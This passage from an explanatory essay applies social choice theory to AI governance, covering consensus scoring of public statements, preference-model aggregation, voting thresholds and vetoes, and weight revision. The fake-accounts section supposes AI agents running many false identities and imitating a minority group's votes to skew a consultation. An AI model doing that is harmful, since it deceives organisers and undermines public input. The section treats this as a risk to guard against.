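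Huang and colleagues value this protection against a "tyranny of the majority", but the scores depend heavily on how the algorithm draws the groups. If it put all 1,000 people in one group, X would score 0.83 and Y 0.60, so the order would reverse. Adding groups also makes a given cut-off harder to reach. To reach Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs 85% in each if there are two groups, but 94% if there are five. A developer that wants to compare surveys with different numbers of groups could remove this effect by taking the geometric mean of the groups' support.

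The cut-off was also close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements probably qualified or failed narrowly. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes on average. If the two groups were equal in size, a score near the cut-off would have a standard error of about 0.05. Chance differences in who saw which statement therefore probably decided some of the principles.

Disagreement in this survey was fairly mild. For about half of the statements, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by at least 75 percentage points. Other selection rules might have produced a similar list, but could give very different results on more divisive questions.

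### Choosing principles as a seat-sharing problem

Suppose 1,000 people choose ten principles for a model specification. They split into blocs of 430, 426 and 144. Each bloc has a separate list of at least ten principles, and its members approve of everything on that list and nothing else. Approval voting adopts the ten principles with the most approvals, so all ten come from the largest bloc's list and the other 570 people get none they approve of. If three people moved from the largest bloc to the second-largest, all ten principles would change.

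Proportional approval voting avoids this by giving less weight to each additional adopted principle that a person approves of. Each person contributes one point for the first such principle, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The set of principles with the most points wins, which gives the three blocs 5, 4 and 1 principles.

D'Hondt's method gave the same numbers for ten council seats, because the figures it compares are the points that each bloc's next principle would add. Brill, Laslier and Skowron proved in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2018) that the two rules always agree when the blocs are separate in this way. Webster's method also has an equivalent, in which successive principles count for 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on.

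| Rule | Bloc of 430 | Bloc of 426 | Bloc of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, with Webster's fractions | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Group-informed consensus, with each bloc as a group | No choice | No choice | No choice |

Group-informed consensus fails here because two of the three groups reject every principle, so they all score zero.

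Real opinions usually overlap. If everyone also approved of six further principles, proportional approval voting would adopt those six, plus two from each of the two larger blocs. It would adopt none of the smallest bloc's own principles, but that bloc's members would still approve of six of the ten. The rule could be hard to apply to Polis data, though, because each of Anthropic's participants voted on only about a seventh of the statements, and someone would have to estimate the missing votes.

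A model has to follow all its principles at once, even if they contradict each other, whereas council members who disagree can take a vote. Anthropic's starting statements included one against censorship, even of potentially offensive content, and another against saying racist or sexist things. A proportional list could easily contain both, and the model or its trainers would then have to decide which took priority. Proportional approval voting may therefore be better for choosing a specification's topics than its rules, since topics rarely contradict each other.

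Besides allotting whole principles, developers can divide influence by varying how often training uses each one. In constitutional training, a model repeatedly picks which of two responses better fits a principle, so principles used more often have more effect. Huang and colleagues mention the option of keeping every statement and using the popular ones more often. In the three-bloc example, training could use the blocs' principles 43%, 42.6% and 14.4% of the time, which would avoid rounding.

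Repetition has a similar effect even when nobody intends it. The word "harmless" appeared six times in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements from the public so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it.

### What does preference training count?

Developers also use people's judgements without turning them into written principles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to score them. The developer then trains the AI model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people will prefer answer x to answer y as

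1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of y − score of x))

Fitting scores to people's comparisons of answers amounts to a voting rule. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so if people compare every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified this rule as the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

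The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order x, y, z and 40 people rank them y, z, x. Answer x wins 60% of its comparisons, y wins 70% and z wins 20%, so training would favour y. Yet 60 of the 100 people prefer x to y. If the developer had left out z, which nobody ranks first, training would have favoured x.

The people who write the candidate answers have some of the power of an agenda-setter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people cannot choose a view that is missing from the answers they see, and that a dataset can have diverse participants and still contain a narrow range of opinions. This applies to OpenAI's survey, in which the company supplied all four answers to every prompt.

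Standard preference training also gives equal weight to each comparison rather than each person. If OpenAI had trained a model directly on its survey, a participant who reviewed 20 prompts would have had four times as much influence as one who reviewed five. A developer can avoid this by giving each person the same total weight or by estimating each person's preferences separately.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) took the second approach with a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. It included only participants with at least 20 responses, which left 2,387. The minimum makes each person's estimated preferences more reliable, but it gives more than a fifth of the participants no weight.

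Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 people would get 5 points of benefit from answer x and 4 from answer y, while 40 people would get nothing from x and 10 from y. A majority prefers x, but x would produce 300 points in total and y would produce 640. In social choice theory, a rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best total to the total the rule achieves.

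Asking for scores captures some of this missing information. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 score answers to "Why is the sky blue?" one at a time, as 16 different personas. The personas combined two levels each of age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Scores are only comparable if a seven from one person means the same as a seven from another, which is a strong assumption. The number of groups also doubles with each new two-level characteristic. Ten characteristics would produce 1,024 groups, or about one for every participant in Anthropic's or OpenAI's survey.

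### Objections to adding up preferences

One theoretical objection is that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem basic to fairness. The Borda count, for example, breaks the condition that the collective order of two options should not depend on how people rank a third. But the theorem shows only that every rule has some fault. Like the Balinski–Young theorem on seats, it gives a developer reason to decide in advance which fault it can best tolerate.

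Another objection is that a single set of rules hides real disagreement. OpenAI accepts that no one set of behaviour will suit everyone, and suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. The three blocs would then not have to compete over matters such as tone. This would not help with rules that protect other people, because if each bloc could choose its own limits on help with weapons, the most permissive limit would determine everyone's risk.

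People may also give different answers after thinking about a question for longer. For example, OpenAI notes that its participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on AI. Advocates of deliberation prefer to bring together a smaller group to hear evidence and debate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly on frontier AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. She argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such an assembly could slow the technology's development.

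Weighting remains a problem when the public deliberates, and a small assembly makes it harder. If 150 members represented the world in proportion to population, India would have about 27 and the United States about six. Most countries have fewer than about 55 million people and would be due less than one member. A lottery would be fair to their citizens on average, but most countries would have no member. Even a perfectly random assembly of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points at the start of its discussions. A developer could reduce these problems by asking an assembly to draft principles and a much larger sample to vote on them.

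Weighting participants does not answer the objection that the developer still makes the decision. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. Developers can reply that they have information about risks that participants lack, and that they remain responsible for what their models do. OpenAI also disclosed setting aside some of the participants' preferences. But it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that it understood what they wanted. Asking the same 1,000 people to vote on the final wording would have been a fairly cheap way to find out.

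## How should thresholds, vetoes and revisions be set?

Once founders have divided the votes, they have to decide how many are needed to act and whether anyone can veto a decision. They also need a way to change these rules later, which is difficult if the members who benefit from them can block any change.

### The power to act, to start and to prevent

A member's share of the power does not show whether the body can do anything. James Coleman, who separated the power to block from the power to rescue, also measured this in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). His three measures are:

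- A body's power to act is its decisiveness.
- A member's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of winning combinations.
- A member's power to start action is its number of swings divided by the number of losing combinations.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. If we ignore abstentions, a winning group must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of elected members, 848 contain at least four. There are 32,768 possible combinations of all 15 members, so the Council's power to act, the share of combinations that can pass a resolution, is only 2.6%.

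On the UN Security Council, a permanent member's vote is decisive in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member's vote is decisive only if exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which can happen in 84 ways. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) derives these counts and the resulting Banzhaf shares.

| | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
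|---|---|---|
| Swings | 848 | 84 |
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.65% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to start action | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council together have slightly less Banzhaf power than one permanent member. But a permanent member's power is almost entirely the power to block. It can stop every resolution that would otherwise pass, and can get fewer than 3% of those that would otherwise fail passed. In practice, the Council is less paralysed than you would expect from these figures, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

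The vetoes matter much more than the threshold. If any nine votes were enough to pass a resolution, 30% of the possible combinations of votes would pass it. Each extra member with a veto would halve the Council's power to act, assuming a resolution still needed the votes of four elected members.

Until 1965, the Council had only six elected members, and a resolution needed seven votes. Its power to act was 2.8%, and enlargement slightly reduced this already low figure, as Coleman noted. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) points out that enlargement also gave each elected member a tiny gain in Banzhaf power.

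One reform can also reduce the concentration of power more than another but do less to help a body act. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) compares two ways to end the single-country veto in the UN Security Council. Requiring four of the five permanent members to agree would lower the paper's index of concentration from 0.081 to 0.075 and raise the power to act to 15.5%. Adding a sixth permanent member and requiring five of the six to agree would lower the index further, to 0.071, but raise the power to act only to 9.1%.

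A threshold high enough to give a member a veto can also make it harder for that member to pass its own proposals. When the United States proposed an 80% threshold for major IMF decisions, the economist John Maynard Keynes objected that it would "limit the power of the US with respect to changes it may desire". Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, quotes this warning and tests it on the IMF's board of governors. The 85% threshold for special decisions gives the United States complete power to prevent action but almost none to start it.

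### Being outvoted or being unable to act

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the best threshold minimises the sum of two costs. The first is the cost each person risks bearing from decisions made by others, which falls as the threshold rises and disappears under unanimity. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the threshold. It rises steeply near unanimity, because nobody can replace a member who holds out for better terms.

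Buchanan and Tullock concluded that one body should use different thresholds for different decisions. People will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, but will accept a lower threshold for routine ones.

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae compared thresholds by how often the outcome goes against a member's wishes. He distinguished unwanted change, when a proposal the member opposes passes, from unwanted stability, when a proposal the member supports fails. The table applies this distinction to nine members who each cast one vote by coin toss.

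| Votes needed | Members who can block | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to start | Unwanted change | Unwanted stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 74.6% | 14.7% | 43.1% | 31.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 25.4% | 43.1% | 14.7% | 7.2% | 31.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 9.0% | 60.9% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 42.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 49.8% |

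A simple majority gives the lowest total of unwanted change and unwanted stability, at 36.3%. Rae found this result, and Michael Taylor proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969).

The result assumes that unwanted change and unwanted stability are equally bad. If unwanted change is between 1.25 and 2 times as bad, six votes is the best threshold in this body. Seven is best between 2 and 3.5 times, eight between 3.5 and 8, and unanimity only above 8. These figures also assume that members vote as if tossing coins, so they are rough, but they show how strong a preference for the status quo must be to justify giving everyone a veto.

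### When one mistake is worse than the other

Some decisions are partly factual, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. Suppose nine reviewers vote on this, each reviewer approves 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. Raising the approval threshold from five votes to six cuts the chance of approving an unsafe model from 2.0% to 0.3%, but raises the chance of rejecting a safe one from 2.0% to 8.6%. If half of all models are unsafe, requiring six votes is better than requiring five when a wrong approval is more than four times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

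Reviewers who rely on the same tests are unlikely to make independent errors, though. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, examined 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated answers from the same model had almost perfectly correlated errors, so asking it three times barely helped. Open-weight models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of reviewers.

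Choosing thresholds by the relative harm of the two errors still cut the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting, and allowing for correlated errors as well raised the reduction to 16%. An AI governance body would probably benefit more from reviewers who use different evidence than from adding similar ones.

A higher threshold can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous jury can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely. A juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may assume that the others have good evidence and vote to convict too. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies that, under general conditions, jurors vote honestly and unanimity works best if they can talk to each other and a split jury leads to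 a mistrial. Reviewers on an AI body should therefore share their evidence before voting, especially if the threshold is high.

### Should stopping be easier than starting?

If a nine-member body requires six votes to deploy a model, any four members can stop it. The best argument for this minority veto is that some deployments are irreversible, while a developer can still release a delayed model later. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

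Speed is another reason to let a minority stop something. Rae cites Rousseau's view that urgent decisions should need smaller majorities. The extreme case is a rule that lets any one member act for the whole group, which Leech illustrates with a fire alarm. A body can also safely let a minority start a process that doesn't commit the body to a result. For example, any four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can require the court to hear a case.

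Letting four members block any model can also do harm, for example by delaying one that would find security flaws before criminals do. The members may block a deployment for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting a domestic company that has fallen behind. They can also demand concessions on other matters in exchange for their approval.

The effect of a threshold also depends on what happens if the body does nothing. If companies can deploy models unless a nine-member body forbids it, a six-vote threshold lets any four members protect a dangerous deployment. A treaty that "requires a two-thirds majority" may therefore be cautious or permissive, depending on which decision needs the votes.

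A temporary pause seems a reasonable compromise. For example, any three of the nine members could stop a deployment for 30 days, after which it could resume unless five voted to extend the pause. The rules could require new evidence for each further pause, to prevent the same three members from pausing the deployment indefinitely. For irreversible releases, the body could still require six votes in advance.

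### The WTO's experience with consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members and decides by consensus, so any member present can block almost any decision by formally objecting. Its treaty allows a vote if consensus fails, but members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995, and soon came to see that vote as a mistake.

Robert Wolfe and Peter Ungphakorn explain this reluctance in *On the Rocks*, an article in Trade, Law and Development (2025). WTO agreements limit government measures such as farm subsidies and import duties. The United States, the EU and China would not comply with limits that a majority imposed on them. Consensus therefore makes governments more likely to carry out what they have agreed.

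Requiring consensus lets a single member disable part of an organisation. The United States has blocked consensus on appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body more than 80 times, although 130 members wanted to fill the posts. The last judge's term ended in November 2020. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal.

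WTO members adopted a "reverse consensus" rule to stop losing countries from vetoing rulings. Under this rule, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. But appointing judges still required ordinary consensus, and the United States used that requirement to block appointments. An AI body that protects its safety evaluators' findings from a veto should also protect their appointments and budget.

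Members can also use a veto as a bargaining chip. In 2014, India blocked an agreement on customs procedures although it had no objection to the text, and won concessions on food stockpiling. This is the hold-out problem that Buchanan and Tullock predicted.

Some WTO members get around the veto by making agreements among themselves. About 70 adopted common rules on regulating services by writing them into their individual commitments, which did not need every member's consent. A group of 66 concluded an agreement on electronic commerce, but the WTO twice failed in 2025 to reach consensus on adopting it, according to *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026). The participants went ahead under interim arrangements.

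The members can't easily correct the rule, because an amendment to it takes effect only if all of them accept it. Naidu also warns about a milder reform, the silence procedure. A small delegation that couldn't keep up with the paperwork might miss the deadline for objecting and so consent by accident.

Consensus may suit an AI treaty that requires each member to change its own laws, since any member can refuse to do so anyway. It seems a poor rule for appointing inspectors or responding to an emergency.

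### Merging and splitting members

Members can also gain influence by changing the number of members. Suppose the three members of the earlier ten-seat council are companies. Jefferson's method gives them 5, 4 and 1 seats, so the two smaller companies have five seats between them. If they merge, the merged company has 570 million users and gets six seats, enough for a simple majority.

Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, single out Jefferson's method because it encourages parties to merge. They see this as an advantage when parliaments divide seats among parties, because it discourages parties from splitting. On an AI council, the method would reward companies for combining, which the council's founders may not want.

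Other methods can reward splitting. Suppose the largest company, with 430 million users, registers six equal subsidiaries as separate members. Under Webster's method, the subsidiaries get six seats instead of the undivided company's four, because each one's exact share of 0.72 seats rounds up to one. Under Jefferson's method, splitting reduces the company's total from five seats to three. Webster's method is therefore safer for countries, which rarely split, than for companies, unless the body counts companies under common ownership as one member.

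Splitting can also change a member's measured voting power. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014), three members have two votes each, and one of them splits into two members with one vote each.

| Votes needed | Banzhaf share before splitting | Combined share after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 of 6 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
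| 6 of 6 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Under unanimity, each of the four members after the split has a quarter of the power, so the two halves of the split member have half between them. With a threshold of five, each half has only an eighth. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two can at most double a member's share, but can also reduce it drastically.

These changes matter if the body divides money or computing time according to voting power. They don't change who wins a vote if one owner controls both halves, because that owner still casts two votes. Splitting is more dangerous when a rule counts members. If three companies have one vote each and one of them registers as three members, it has three of the five votes and can win any simple-majority vote alone.

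### Fake members of the public

A public consultation is easier to manipulate than a council because one person can open many accounts. Aziz and colleagues call false identities "virtually impossible to detect" in open, anonymous settings such as the internet. AI agents make this worse because they can write different comments for each account and answer follow-up questions.

A few fake accounts can reverse a close vote. If 520 of 1,000 people support a rule and 480 oppose it, 41 fake accounts opposing it would change the result. A selection rule that protects minorities can be even more vulnerable. Statement Y in the previous section had 60% support in each of two opinion groups, of 900 and 100 people, and a group-informed consensus score of 0.36. If 100 fake accounts join the small group and reject the statement, total support falls only from 60% to 55%, but the score halves to 0.18. To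 be placed in the small group, the accounts would have to vote like its members on other statements, which AI agents could probably do if they could see how those members had voted.

The best way to stop people from gaining influence through extra accounts is for the organisers to choose the participants, for example by drawing names at random from a population register and checking identities. However, identity checks exclude people without documents and discourage those who fear their government. They also can't stop a real participant from letting a chatbot answer.

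Open consultations are still useful for collecting ideas and objections. A good argument is worth considering even if a machine wrote it, but the developer shouldn't treat a thousand copies of it as evidence of public support.

### Keeping weights up to date

Weights based on computing power or user numbers need frequent updates. If one member of a body has 20% of its members' computing power and expands its capacity by 10% every month while the others stay the same, it will have 44% after a year.

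**Automatic revision** recalculates the weights by formula whenever new figures arrive. It prevents members from blocking updates, but voting power could shift during a negotiation. Members could also rent chips or count inactive accounts just before the figures were due. A 12-month average would reduce both problems. The fast-growing member would then have 33% of the votes after a year, and one month of rented chips would have a twelfth of the effect.

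**Scheduled revision** applies the formula on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. Members know when their votes will change, and auditors have time to check the figures. The weights are out of date between revisions. A cap on how far they can move each time would prevent sudden changes. If the body divides whole seats, it should use a divisor method to avoid the population paradox.

**Negotiated revision** lets members correct a formula that measures the wrong thing, for instance if new chips or more efficient training make the old measure of computing power misleading. But members who would lose votes have a reason to delay. A fixed date for negotiations does not solve this, as the IMF's quota reviews show.

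The default outcome when members fail to agree may matter more than how often they meet. If six of nine members must approve new weights, any four who would lose from the change can block it. If the new weights instead take effect unless six members reject them, any four who would gain can ensure that the change goes through. The second rule resembles the WTO's reverse consensus, but doesn't require every member to agree to a rejection.

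The most practical approach for an AI body is probably to revise the weights on a fixed schedule, using audited figures averaged over 12 months, and to have each revision take effect by default. Members would negotiate only changes to the formula itself. Those changes should need more than a simple majority, because otherwise five of the nine members could rewrite the weights in their own favour. But they should not need unanimity, because the member that gained most from an outdated formula could then block any change.
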